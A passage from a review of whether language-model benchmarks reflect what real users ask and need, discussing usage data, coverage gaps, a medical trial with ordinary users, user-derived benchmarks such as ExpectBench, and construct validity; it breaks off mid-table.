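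OpenAI has since extended the data. In August 2026, its *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses, while multimedia, mainly making and analyzing images, had grown to 7.8%. People were more than twice as likely to ask for a finished product or a completed task at work as elsewhere. The October update, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers use through September 2026. It notes that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they still exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

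Claude's users write more code than ChatGPT's. Coding was the top use in Anthropic's February 2026 data, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what Claude produced. In the chat product and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, the most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), and code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The two reports classify different things and cover different products, so they aren't evidence that coding declined. A test suite's fit does depend on whose users one counts, since a suite full of software problems suits Claude's users much better than ChatGPT's.

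### Which common uses have a suitable test

Miller and Tang derived six kinds of language model use from a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, then checked them against the 100 most common work tasks in more than four million Claude conversations. Those tasks covered just over half of all requests. For each use, they chose the test that best met five criteria, such as whether its questions resemble real requests and whether it covers a broad range of content.

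| Use | Share of requests (%) | Best available test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1 | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9 | none |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5 | Arena's creative-writing votes |
| Information retrieval | 16.6 | SimpleQA |
| Summarization | 16.6 | MRCR |
| Data structuring | 4.0 | none |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. In WebDev Arena, people vote on websites and small applications that models build. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The tests that AI companies reported covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarization. Miller and Tang had to search more widely to find any test of writing, and they found no widely used test of reviewing work or of data structuring, such as converting a reference list from one citation style to another.

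The gap for reviewing work is probably smaller than the table implies. Miller and Tang count "modify existing software to correct errors", which SWE-bench Verified tests, as both technical assistance and reviewing work. The other kind of reviewing, such as commenting on the tone of an email, lacks a test, though many people want it. About two thirds of the writing messages in the ChatGPT study asked for changes to text the user had supplied, which comes to at least 16% of all messages.

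MRCR is a looser match for summarization than the table implies. In this test, a model must retrieve a particular passage from among similar ones hidden in a long artificial text. A model could do this perfectly and still write a poor summary of a board meeting. Miller and Tang compared models on a different test, FACTS Grounding, which checks whether an answer sticks to a supplied document. They made all of these matches by their own judgment in 2025, and their data on use came only from work tasks, so the table leaves out personal requests such as writing a birthday poem.

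A test can also cover less than its name suggests. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchBrowser* that a poetry benchmark may contain no haiku. Their tool searches more than twenty collections of tests for questions that match a use described in plain words. A buyer looking for a model to write haiku can then see whether existing tests cover haiku, and whether tests of supposedly the same skill rank the models in the same order.

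Bohacek and colleagues looked for gaps in ten benchmarks using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, which another model then labels. They measured how strongly the benchmarks' text activated each feature, compared with the average feature. English football, particularly Manchester's teams, was among the best-covered subjects, while 314 features were missing altogether, including some legal ones. The method identifies what the tests leave out but doesn't measure whether anyone needs it. MMLU, which includes law questions, was not among the ten, so a developer who uses it may already have filled some of the legal gaps.

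### Climate questions from textbooks and from users

Unlike either of these studies, *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) directly compared test questions with users' questions on the same subject. The 3,083 test questions came from ClimaQA, a test that language models generated from graduate textbooks, with experts checking a small part. The users' questions were 6,070 that people had asked language models. Half of these came from members of the French public using a climate chatbot, and the rest from two public collections of general conversations.

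A language model labeled each question by topic, by intent, and by the form of answer the user seemed to expect. It could give up to three labels of each kind, in order of importance. Three labels get weights in the ratio 3:2:1, so a question mainly about energy, secondarily about policy and lastly about public opinion counts 50%, 33% and 17% toward those topics. Adding up the weights gives each collection a profile, and the researchers compared profiles $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

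$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with nothing in common. If a test were 90% atmospheric science and 10% policy, and users' questions were 30% atmospheric science and 70% policy, the similarity would be $0.34/(0.906 \times 0.762)$, or about 0.49.

The three collections of users' questions came from different services but had topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another. The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in the test than among users' questions, while the test had almost no questions about climate policy and the shift to cleaner energy, which users often asked about. Up to 60% of the test questions were requests to look up a fact, about 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice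 or help with a piece of writing. The test mostly called for a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, whereas users' questions seemed to call for paragraphs and lists.

A test about the atmosphere will naturally contain more facts to look up, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions on atmospheric science. The test questions and the questions people ask still differed in intent and answer form.

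The study can't show that climate tests in general are misaligned, because both sets of test questions belong to the same family. ClimaQA was also designed to test graduate-level climate science, and it seems to do that. The mismatch is a problem only if someone treats the score as a measure of how well a model serves the public. A model predicted the "expected" answer forms from the first message of each conversation, and nobody asked the users. A person whose question was labeled as needing several paragraphs might have been happy with two sentences.

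Liu and colleagues suggest drawing new test questions from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose topics had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.88 with the questions people asked. This would add questions on policy and energy, and answers would be easier to check against a written source. It would not do much to cover users' intents, since the reports contain no reference answers for tasks such as writing a speech to a town council.

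### A medical trial with ordinary users

A test can cover the right subject without measuring what happens when people use the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an Oxford-led randomized trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They then chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

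Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition comes up in a participant's conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
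| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The table shows where much of the knowledge got lost. Some of it never came up, often because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost when participants gave their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better at picking out the right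 suggestions than chance. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the users' poor results. They picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20%, and overall the two scores were largely uncorrelated. Using a language model to play the patient didn't help much either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to how well real people had named conditions.

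The models had enough medical knowledge to name the condition, but they were worse at getting a worried person to mention the missing symptom and at making the important suggestion stand out. Neither more professional exams nor more questions like WinoGrande's would have revealed this problem. Using real people's questions as test items would not be enough either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, which draws on more than a million real conversations and includes earlier turns, but grades a single response against a checklist.

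The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. They may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results for users. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. Choosing a course of action is a weaker example of the gap than identifying conditions, since the models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model alone and its users could be due to chance.

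### The case for hard tests

A difficult exam can be useful even if users don't ask the kind of questions on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) argues that a test is useful when it separates models. Easy questions separate them badly. Suppose one model answers 98% of everyday factual questions correctly and another 99%. If each model gets a separate random sample of questions, the gap reaches twice its standard error at about 1,200 questions per model. If the same two models score 50% and 60% on a hard exam, about 200 questions per model are enough. If the stronger model on the exam is also more reliable on ordinary questions, the exam can identify it with far fewer questions.

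The argument works best for correctness. Easy questions separate models well if the grader measures something else. Models that all know the capital of Australia can still differ a lot in how they answer. On YapBench, for example, excess length varied tenfold across models.

Rare questions can also matter more than common ones. Imagine a user who asks 99 everyday questions, where a wrong answer wastes one minute, and one expert question, say about a tax return, where a wrong answer costs five hours. Model A gets 2% of the everyday questions wrong and has a 40% chance of failing the expert one. For model B, the figures are 10% and 20%. Model A gives about 98 good answers out of 100 and model B about 90, but the expected loss is

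$$99 \times 0.02 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 300 \approx 122 \text{ minutes}$$

with A and only about 70 minutes with B. A test suite that copied the mix of users' questions and gave each one equal weight would pick the wrong model for this user.

Ordinary people do ask such questions. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, tax conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic also found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Weighting conversations by tokens would therefore make one about an app count more than fifteen times as much as an explanation. But token use doesn't measure importance, and a short explanation of a lump in the breast may matter more than an app.

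But this argument supports testing areas where mistakes do serious harm, and existing exams don't necessarily cover those areas. It gives more reason to test questions about tax returns, tenancy disputes or drug interactions than obscure questions in physics.

Some users want more expertise than they get. In the 2024 survey, a few people complained of vague or invented answers in specialized fields. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each request. Requests that led to an academic paper averaged more than 16 years, roughly a bachelor's degree, and 15% of them were at doctoral level. Requests for recipes and guidance needed fewer than 10. Difficult wording is only a rough sign of a difficult question, but a model that fails at doctoral level will fail to help some of the people writing papers.

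### Evidence that could decide between the views

The defenders and the critics of hard tests make different predictions, so the dispute should be possible to settle. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of many models, have them bring their own tasks, and measure the results, with costly mistakes counting for more. They could then fit

$$\text{result} = a + b \times \text{hard-test score} + c \times \text{everyday-test score} + \text{error}$$

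across the models. If $c$ is close to zero, everyday tests add nothing once the hard scores are known, and the mismatch with typical use does little harm. If $c$ is large, developers who look only at hard tests are missing something that users would notice. The answer could well differ between medicine and travel plans, which would be a reason to run the analysis separately for each intent.

The researchers would need a better outcome measure than satisfaction, because a person who received confident but wrong advice about a headache may still be satisfied. Doctors can supply the right answers for medical scenarios, but for a question about a leaving present, the researchers might have to ask a week later whether the person bought any of the suggestions.

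The evidence so far is mixed. Arena's voters liked reasoning models less than benchmark scores would predict, and MedQA scores did not reliably predict how people did in the medical trial. Both findings count against relying on hard tests alone. But the trial compared only three models, all from 2024, so it can't show whether a much more capable model would have helped people more. Repeating it with current models would be fairly cheap, because the scenarios and doctors' answers already exist and participants were paid about £2,900 in total.

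## Benchmarks built from users' own reports and follow-up messages

Some researchers have built tests from users' own reports and follow-up messages instead of comparing existing tests with what people ask. One group collected requests that people chose to report, and another studied what people typed after a first answer fell short. Many users also run small tests of their own before they choose a model.

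### Requests that users reported, graded by intent

In February 2024, Wang and colleagues followed up their survey of 411 users by asking people for five to ten real conversations each. For each conversation, participants named the service, pasted in the text and chose their intent. The resulting benchmark, User Reported Scenarios, has 1,846 requests from 712 people in 23 countries. One person wanted an English name for a cat, and another asked for the best order in which to watch the Marvel films. About a third of the requests came under advice, creativity or leisure.

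Ten models answered 1,024 of the requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4, that counted as an 8. The judge's prompt named the user's intent and listed five criteria for it:

| Factual question | Leisure request |
|---|---|
| Factuality | User satisfaction |
| User satisfaction | Engagement |
| Clarity | Appropriateness |
| Completeness | Creativity |
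| Logical coherence | Factuality |

Engagement means that an answer is interesting and helps the user relax. An accurate but dull answer should therefore lose points if the user asked for a list of films, but not if they asked what bitcoin is.

The criteria only partly match the group's own survey. For leisure, they favor entertaining answers but give the judge no particular reason to prefer concise ones, which most respondents wanted. The leisure list leaves out clarity, the only criterion whose definition mentions concise language. It includes user satisfaction, as every list does, and defines it as requiring a "comprehensive and appropriate answer". The prompt includes a warning that longer answers aren't necessarily better, but the warning appears for every intent.

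GPT-4 estimated whether each answer would meet the user's needs, based on the request and the intent. Users didn't rate their satisfaction with these answers either. The researchers and GPT-4 therefore decided what counted as doing well on tasks that users had chosen.

### How well the scores matched satisfaction

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues asked 420 participants how satisfied they were with language models for each intent. Average satisfaction correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.95 across the six intents. Advice, creativity and leisure scored lower than the other three on both measures.

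With only six intents, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.95 correlation runs from about 0.6 to 0.99. The correlation is also calculated across kinds of request, not across models. If every model did worse on leisure requests than on factual questions, and users noticed, the benchmark could rank the ten models in the wrong order and the correlation could still be 0.95.

In a second check, which did compare models, five annotators chose between pairs of answers to 400 of the requests. Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the models from the 350 usable choices, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark's. This is good evidence that GPT-4's judgments of which models were better roughly matched people's, although 350 choices is only about eight per pair of models. Like the Prolific raters, the annotators were judging answers to other people's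 requests.

GPT-4o came first with 8.15, ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 7.50. The size of its lead is less certain than its rank, because the judge was from the same model family as GPT-4o. The two models scored about the same when Claude wrote the reference answers, but GPT-4o was still ahead when Qwen, Alibaba's model, wrote the references and did the judging.

The scores also represent the 23 countries less evenly than the collection does. Wang and colleagues' separate results for English and Chinese imply that about four fifths of the tested requests were in Chinese and only about eight of the leisure requests were in English.

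### Expectations extracted from follow-up messages

Li and colleagues took their grading criteria from users' later messages. Their benchmark, ExpectBench, came out in July 2026.

Li and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of 4.8 million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They kept conversations of 3 to 15 turns in which the first answer had at least 450 tokens, or roughly 340 English words. They removed conversations about coding and mathematics, where answers are usually right or wrong. A language model then used each first request and its follow-ups to list what the user had wanted from the first answer. They instructed it to skip new requests, trivial points and mechanical instructions, and not to infer wishes that the user had never expressed. After a manual review, they had 12,000 conversations with 34,876 of these expectations, about three per conversation.

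In one conversation, a job applicant gave ChatGPT his résumé and asked for a cover letter. He then asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, and more personality and fun. He found the next version "a bit too excited" and suggested a witty joke instead. Later he wanted the letter to say he had just returned to America from China. The language model turned his messages into five expectations: a concise letter, a personable tone with subtle humor, specific references to the résumé, a mention of his return, and a smooth connection between that mention and the rest of the letter.

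To test another model, Li and colleagues give it only the first request. GPT-4o then scores the answer on each expectation, from 1 if the answer doesn't address it to 5 if every required element is explicitly there. A score of 3 means that a key element is missing. Suppose a new cover letter gets 5 for using the résumé, 3 for its tone, 2 for concision, and 1 for each of the two expectations about China. Its score is

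$$\frac{5 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1}{5} = 2.4$$

The best of the six tested models, GPT-4o, averaged 2.72. The other five averaged between 2.00 and 2.69.

Four people also scored answers on 283 of the expectations. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.963 with theirs and a kappa of 0.626. Correlation can be higher than kappa because it ignores constant differences, so a judge that always scored one point below people would correlate perfectly with them but never match their exact scores. GPT-4o therefore seems reliable at telling which answers meet an expectation better, and somewhat less reliable at assigning the exact score. These figures don't measure whether the extracted expectations were what the users had wanted.

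### Ten dimensions, with length spread across several

GPT-4o also sorted the expectations into ten dimensions: contextuality, creativity, coherence, conciseness, consistency, empathy, versatility, practicality, engagement and compliance. Practicality and compliance made up a substantial part of the total and were among the dimensions on which models scored lowest. Models scored higher on coherence and consistency.

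These labels don't reliably show whether users want short or long answers, or factual or creative ones. Conciseness has its own dimension, but no dimension covers requests for more detail. In Li and colleagues' examples, a request to extend a discussion to 800 words falls under coherence, and a request for a longer and more captivating horoscope falls under engagement. The extraction rule against mechanical instructions may also have removed some plain requests for shorter answers. Compliance combines factual accuracy with following the user's directions, so a low score could mean false statements or a poem in the wrong style. Creativity includes a request for a girl in a field with a butterfly on her hand, which is more about particular content than originality.

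### Could anyone have guessed?

Li and colleagues conclude that models fall short mainly because they fail to infer what users value. They asked models to predict up to ten of a user's expectations from the first request, and the best model's predictions covered only about 40% of the user's actual expectations.

Some of those expectations may have been impossible to guess. The job applicant's résumé mentioned nine years in China, but he decided he wanted a joke only after seeing several drafts. In another case, a user asked for descriptions of six fantasy countries under headings such as religion, economy and ruler. GPT-4o filled in the headings and scored 1 and 2 out of 5, because the user later wanted to know which countries were neighbors and which real civilizations could serve as inspiration. These are useful ideas, but the first answer did what the user asked.

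The close scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4o was only 0.03 points ahead of the best small model, although it is far more capable on most tests. If the main obstacle were a lack of skill at reading users, one would expect a larger gap. A simple test would be to have people predict the follow-ups from the first request. If they also covered about 40%, most of the shortfall would come from missing information, whereas 80% would mean Li and colleagues are largely right that the models lack skill at reading users.

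The extraction can also go wrong. One user wanted a fictional forum conversation about a children's television block, and one of the extracted "expectations" is that the "user community" wants the block to develop its own identity. That looks like an opinion of the invented forum members rather than a wish about the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 5 on all four expectations, and Li and colleagues present the case as a success.

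They also tried to improve the answers with a method called LENS. A small language model reads the request and condenses what the user probably expects into a few lists of numbers. A layer between the two models, the only part that needs training, converts these lists into a form the main model can use to guide its answer.

| ExpectBench score (out of 5) | Llama 3.1 8B | With LENS | Mistral 7B | With LENS |
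|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 2.14 | 2.49 | 2.42 | 2.61 |
| Creativity | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Practicality | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Compliance | 2.03 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| All expectations | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.39 | 2.50 |

LENS improved every dimension slightly. Ordinary training on answers that GPT-4o had written to satisfy the expectations brought the two models to 2.33 and 2.44, about 0.05 points below LENS. The small gains could mean that the requests contain few clues to the expectations, or that the small model was too weak to find them. GPT-4o judged the answers, and no users compared them.

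### Users who had nothing to add

A follow-up message shows what one answer lacked. If ChatGPT's first cover letter described the applicant's work history correctly, he had no reason to mention it, so the expectations may not include accuracy on this point. A new model could then score well by including the joke and the return from China, even if it invented a job. Most of the examples give credit for including something, as do the checklists that developers use as training rewards.

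People who were happy with the first answer usually leave no expectations for ExpectBench to record. Suppose 100 people ask for a cover letter, 70 use the first draft, and 30 come back to ask for more humor. All the recorded expectations come from those 30. A model that put a joke in every letter would score better on ExpectBench but might annoy many of the other 70. Some of the 70 may also have settled for the draft out of frustration, and the benchmark misses what they wanted too. So a score of 2.72 doesn't mean that users in general got about half of what they wanted.

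The filters narrow the sample further. Requests average 366 tokens in ExpectBench, compared with about 30 in User Reported Scenarios, so ExpectBench mostly represents people with long, detailed tasks. Because every first answer had at least 450 tokens, the data also contain no complaints about answers of a sentence or two. This would tend to make requests for brevity look more common, and requests for detail less common, than they are across all conversations.

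The tested models were also out of date when the benchmark appeared. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other five have only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the low scores don't measure how well the leading models of 2026 anticipate what users want.

### How users test models for themselves

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied what users call vibe-testing, which means trying a model on their own work to see whether it suits them. They recruited 51 volunteers through social media. Nearly all had a technical background, about half were experts in AI or machine learning, and 92% used AI tools every day.

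Most respondents (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. Based on the published percentages, 38 of the 44 people who answered this question said yes. This high share is less surprising than it may seem, because one such model was enough for a yes. If one model in five felt different from its scores, someone who had tried ten would have an 89% chance of having met at least one. When the researchers asked how closely impressions matched benchmark results in general, half the respondents chose 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, so they apparently find benchmarks informative but incomplete.

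| Quality | Say benchmarks measure it poorly (%) | Among their main criteria for answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with their own workflow | 61 | 41 |
| Style or tone | 41 | 33 |
| Handling of ambiguity | 34 | 18 |
| Stability and consistency | 32 | 20 |
| Clarity | 27 | 59 |
| Correctness | not listed | 92 |
| Conciseness | not listed | 16 |

Correctness, which answer keys already measure, was by far the most common criterion. Unlike answer keys, these users also checked whether a correct answer was usable, for instance whether a programmer could paste the code into an existing project. Nearly three quarters tried tasks from their own work, 45% gave deliberately vague instructions, and 39% reran the same prompt to see whether the answer changed. Only 16% counted conciseness among their main criteria, so the complaints about long answers reported in other studies may not be typical of this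 group.

The survey's wording may have influenced some of these answers. Before the questions, participants read a definition of vibe-testing that mentioned workflow, clarity, tone and ambiguity. Workflow, tone and ambiguity were then the three qualities that participants most often said benchmarks miss. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, in which people looked for similar qualities. But they had searched for phrases such as "feels" and "works better for me", so the collection can't show how common such judgments are.

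### Stating a wish can change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues then imitated vibe-testing with 100 short programming tasks. They invented four users, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. A language model rewrote each task in each user's words, adding that user's situation and wishes. Pairs of models answered the original tasks, the rewritten ones, and rewordings that added nothing personal. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, judge models, which were given the user's description in all three conditions, chose between the answers.

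| Comparisons won by GPT-5.1 (%) | Original task | Neutral rewording | Task with the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-OSS-20B, for the beginner | 3 | 6 | 77 |
| Against GPT-OSS-20B, for the advanced developer | 91 | 93 | 58 |
| Against GPT-4o, for the beginner | 9 | 8 | 94 |
| Against GPT-4o, for the advanced developer | 88 | 95 | 82 |

GPT-5.1 tends to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from the same company, explains its code like a tutor, so the beginner was better off with GPT-OSS-20B on the original tasks. When a request for explanations was added, GPT-5.1 supplied them and usually won. A ranking based on requests that don't state the user's preferences partly measures which model's default style suits the user. How well a model adapts may matter more to someone who writes detailed requests.

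The effect didn't appear for the beginner, for whom Qwen3-32B beat the smaller Qwen3-14B 54% of the time with or without the added wishes. The rewritten tasks were much longer and added several requirements at once, so the experiment can't show which changes mattered.

Human judgments have not confirmed the reversals either. Six graduate students compared some of the same answers, and on the original tasks they agreed with the judge models 89% of the time. On eight comparisons from the rewritten tasks, they agreed with the judge models about individual qualities no more than expected by chance, and they hardly agreed with one another. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive and suggest that the long answers made the task too demanding.

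### What each method can capture

The methods draw on users at different points, and each loses something different:

| Method | What comes from users | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User Reported Scenarios | Requests and the intent behind them | What the person wanted from the answer |
| ExpectBench | Corrections and additions after a first answer | Satisfied users, and what the first answer got right |
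| Informal testing | The task, the criteria and the verdict | People who don't test models, and a common basis for comparing results |
| Interviews after a chat | Opinions of a conversation that has just ended | Wishes that people don't think to mention |

Interviews can reach people who had no complaint. In their Mechanical Turk interviews, Liu and colleagues found that the models did better at understanding requests (2.60 out of 3) than at meeting needs (2.29). Participants also asked for pictures and up-to-date information. ExpectBench excludes conversations with images, so it would miss much of the demand for pictures. But interviews reach only people who agree to take part, and the researchers discarded about 40% of the sessions as incomplete or low-quality.

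User Reported Scenarios and ExpectBench also both grade only a single reply, so a model that responds to the cover-letter request by asking what tone the applicant would like would probably score 1 on all five expectations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark. When nobody could guess what the user wants, a short question might serve the user better than a long draft. An informal tester can answer the question, see the next reply, and decide whether the exchange was worth the trouble.

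A chat service could combine some of these strengths by asking a random sample of users, including people who left after one answer, what they had wanted and whether they got it. For those who had written follow-ups, researchers could compare their answers with the expectations that a language model extracted. This would show how often the extraction is right. The survey would also show how much the wishes of users who wrote no follow-ups differ from those of users who did.

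## What the gaps mean for the validity of scores

Even if a chat service asked all its users what they wanted, it would still have to show that its scores measure how well a model provides it. Psychologists faced the same problem because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct and explains how a researcher can defend the claim that a test measures one.

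In their example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs only that correlation. If she says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Her case is stronger if the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and hardly correlate with career plans.

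Likewise, a developer can report only that a reward model predicts human votes. But if she calls its score "helpfulness", she has to show that the model isn't mainly responding to length or a confident tone. The tests with rewritten answers were meant to check this.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two general ways a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, as a driving test held entirely in a parking lot would. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores vary with something other than that quality. For example, poor readers may lose marks on a wordy science exam, and a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test may score too high.

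A language model may lose marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format, or gain them for padding. The method used to read its multiple-choice answers also affects its score. When Lyu and colleagues tested the small model Mistral-7B on MMLU, its score ranged from 38.5% to 59.7% depending on how they determined which option it had chosen. The model was the same each time, so the 21-point difference came from the method alone.

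### Sorting the findings

| Finding | Problem | Claim that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' usual tests include no film recommendations or tactful emails | Underrepresentation | This model is the best for general use |
| Medical exam questions don't test whether a model can draw out a missing symptom | Underrepresentation | This model will help patients name their condition |
| Standard reward models barely beat chance on writing once obvious errors are gone | Underrepresentation | The score measures good writing |
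| Reward models choose padded answers more often than people do | Irrelevant variance | A higher score means a better answer |
| Asking a model for detail raises its win rate on AlpacaEval | Irrelevant variance | A higher win rate means a more capable model |
| Medical rubrics give most of their weight to mentioning things | Both | A higher score means better advice |
| Survey priorities in PRISM didn't predict which text features people rewarded | Doubtful criterion | Ratings, or surveys, show what users want |
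| Paid participants said accuracy mattered, then mostly chose answers labeled as false | Doubtful criterion | Choices show how much people value truth |

Whether a feature counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas. One might well call it irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but American teachers count it as part of a broader "mathematical power". The dispute over length on Arena is partly about which construct to measure. A liking for long answers belongs in a measure of what visitors prefer, but it distorts a measure of how much useful content an answer has.

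The problem in the PRISM and Mechanical Turk studies is the criterion, the outside measure a researcher uses to check a score. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no better than the test. They imagine a psychologist who treats the number of dots in a patient's drawing as a sign of a rigid personality and checks it against a psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist finds the patient easygoing but calls him rigid after seeing him straighten a desk blotter. The number of dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. If the two measures disagree, either could be wrong, or the idea of rigidity behind both could be confused.

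When a user's survey answers and her ratings disagree, either could be wrong, or she may want different things for different tasks. A researcher who says that surveys "fail to predict" preferences assumes that the ratings are the real preferences.

A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. They came to trust thermometers over touch because different observers got the same reading and samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature. A reward model could in principle become more trustworthy than human votes in this way, but it would need comparable evidence from outside those votes, such as a finding that people who followed the higher-scoring advice did better.

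Consistency alone doesn't make a judge's scores valid, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), based on about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models, warns against reporting only how well a judge agrees with human labels. Researchers should also check whether the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

### How the weights decide the winner

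Suppose that a benchmark has two parts, expert problems and requests for advice. Model A scores 90 on the expert problems and 60 on advice, while model B scores 80 and 75. If the expert problems have a weight of $w$, the totals are

$$A = 90w + 60(1-w), \qquad B = 80w + 75(1-w)$$

| Weight on expert problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 79 |
| 60% | 78 | 78 |
| 20% | 66 | 76 |

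Model A wins whenever the expert problems get more than 60% of the weight. The models and their answers are the same in every row. An engineering firm might want the weights in the first row and a person planning a wedding those in the last, so a benchmark's designers choose for both when they publish only one total. One way to set the weights is to match the mix of users' requests, though rare expert questions may deserve more weight if mistakes on them do more harm.

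Reweighting the parts of a score can't fix a part that measures the wrong thing. If 20 of model B's 75 points for advice came from a judge giving padded answers higher scores, its proper score for advice would be 55, and model A would lead overall however the parts were weighted.

For *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find questions that people had typed on web pages, then matched each one with the most similar question from 18 existing tests with answer keys. The resulting 4,000 questions followed the web's mix of topics more closely than the original tests did. Model rankings on this set had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and rankings on a harder subset reached 0.96. Ten of thirteen general tests had a correlation above 0.5 with Chatbot Arena, but only one of eight specialized tests did.

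This is encouraging for anyone who lacks the resources to collect votes, but the method can select only existing questions that have an answer key. The closest match for a request for a wedding toast might be a trivia question about weddings. The result also depends on using Arena as the criterion, and Ni and colleagues found that Arena's visitors ask more technical questions than web users do.

Scores can also weight parts of a single skill unevenly. Diddee and colleagues used their search tool to look for test questions about writing a function in various programming languages. A judge model rated about 87% of the results for Python as relevant, but only 10% for Go. For stories, the share rated relevant ranged from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A programmer who works in Go therefore has reason to treat a general coding score as mostly a measure of performance in Python.

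Tests that seem to cover the same subject can also rank models differently. In a study of only eight models, some near the top of a quiz on Hinduism ranked almost last on related items from HellaSwag. The conflict is less alarming than it sounds, because those items ask a model to complete a passage on, say, how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which takes little knowledge of the religion.

### Valid for which claim?

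Messick held that validity applies to how people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. *Validity*, a chapter of the American standards for psychological and educational testing, gives the example of a conscientiousness test that a counselor, an employer and a researcher could all use. Each use needs its own supporting argument.

Whether MedQA is valid therefore depends on what its scores are claimed to show. A high score is decent evidence that a model knows what a medical licensing exam covers, but in the Oxford trial it poorly predicted whether people who used the model could name their condition. An Arena rating may also predict votes accurately yet provide little evidence of whether the winning answers were true. As with the climate questions, a mismatch between a benchmark and users' requests matters only if someone claims that the score shows how well a model serves those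 users.

A benchmark's questions don't have to look like users' requests. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who tests job applicants with blocks. He doesn't care whether they can handle blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about. A physics exam could predict which model gives better advice on a lease, but anyone who claims this would still have to test it on people's own tasks.

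### What reviews of benchmarks found

Test-makers often leave out such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
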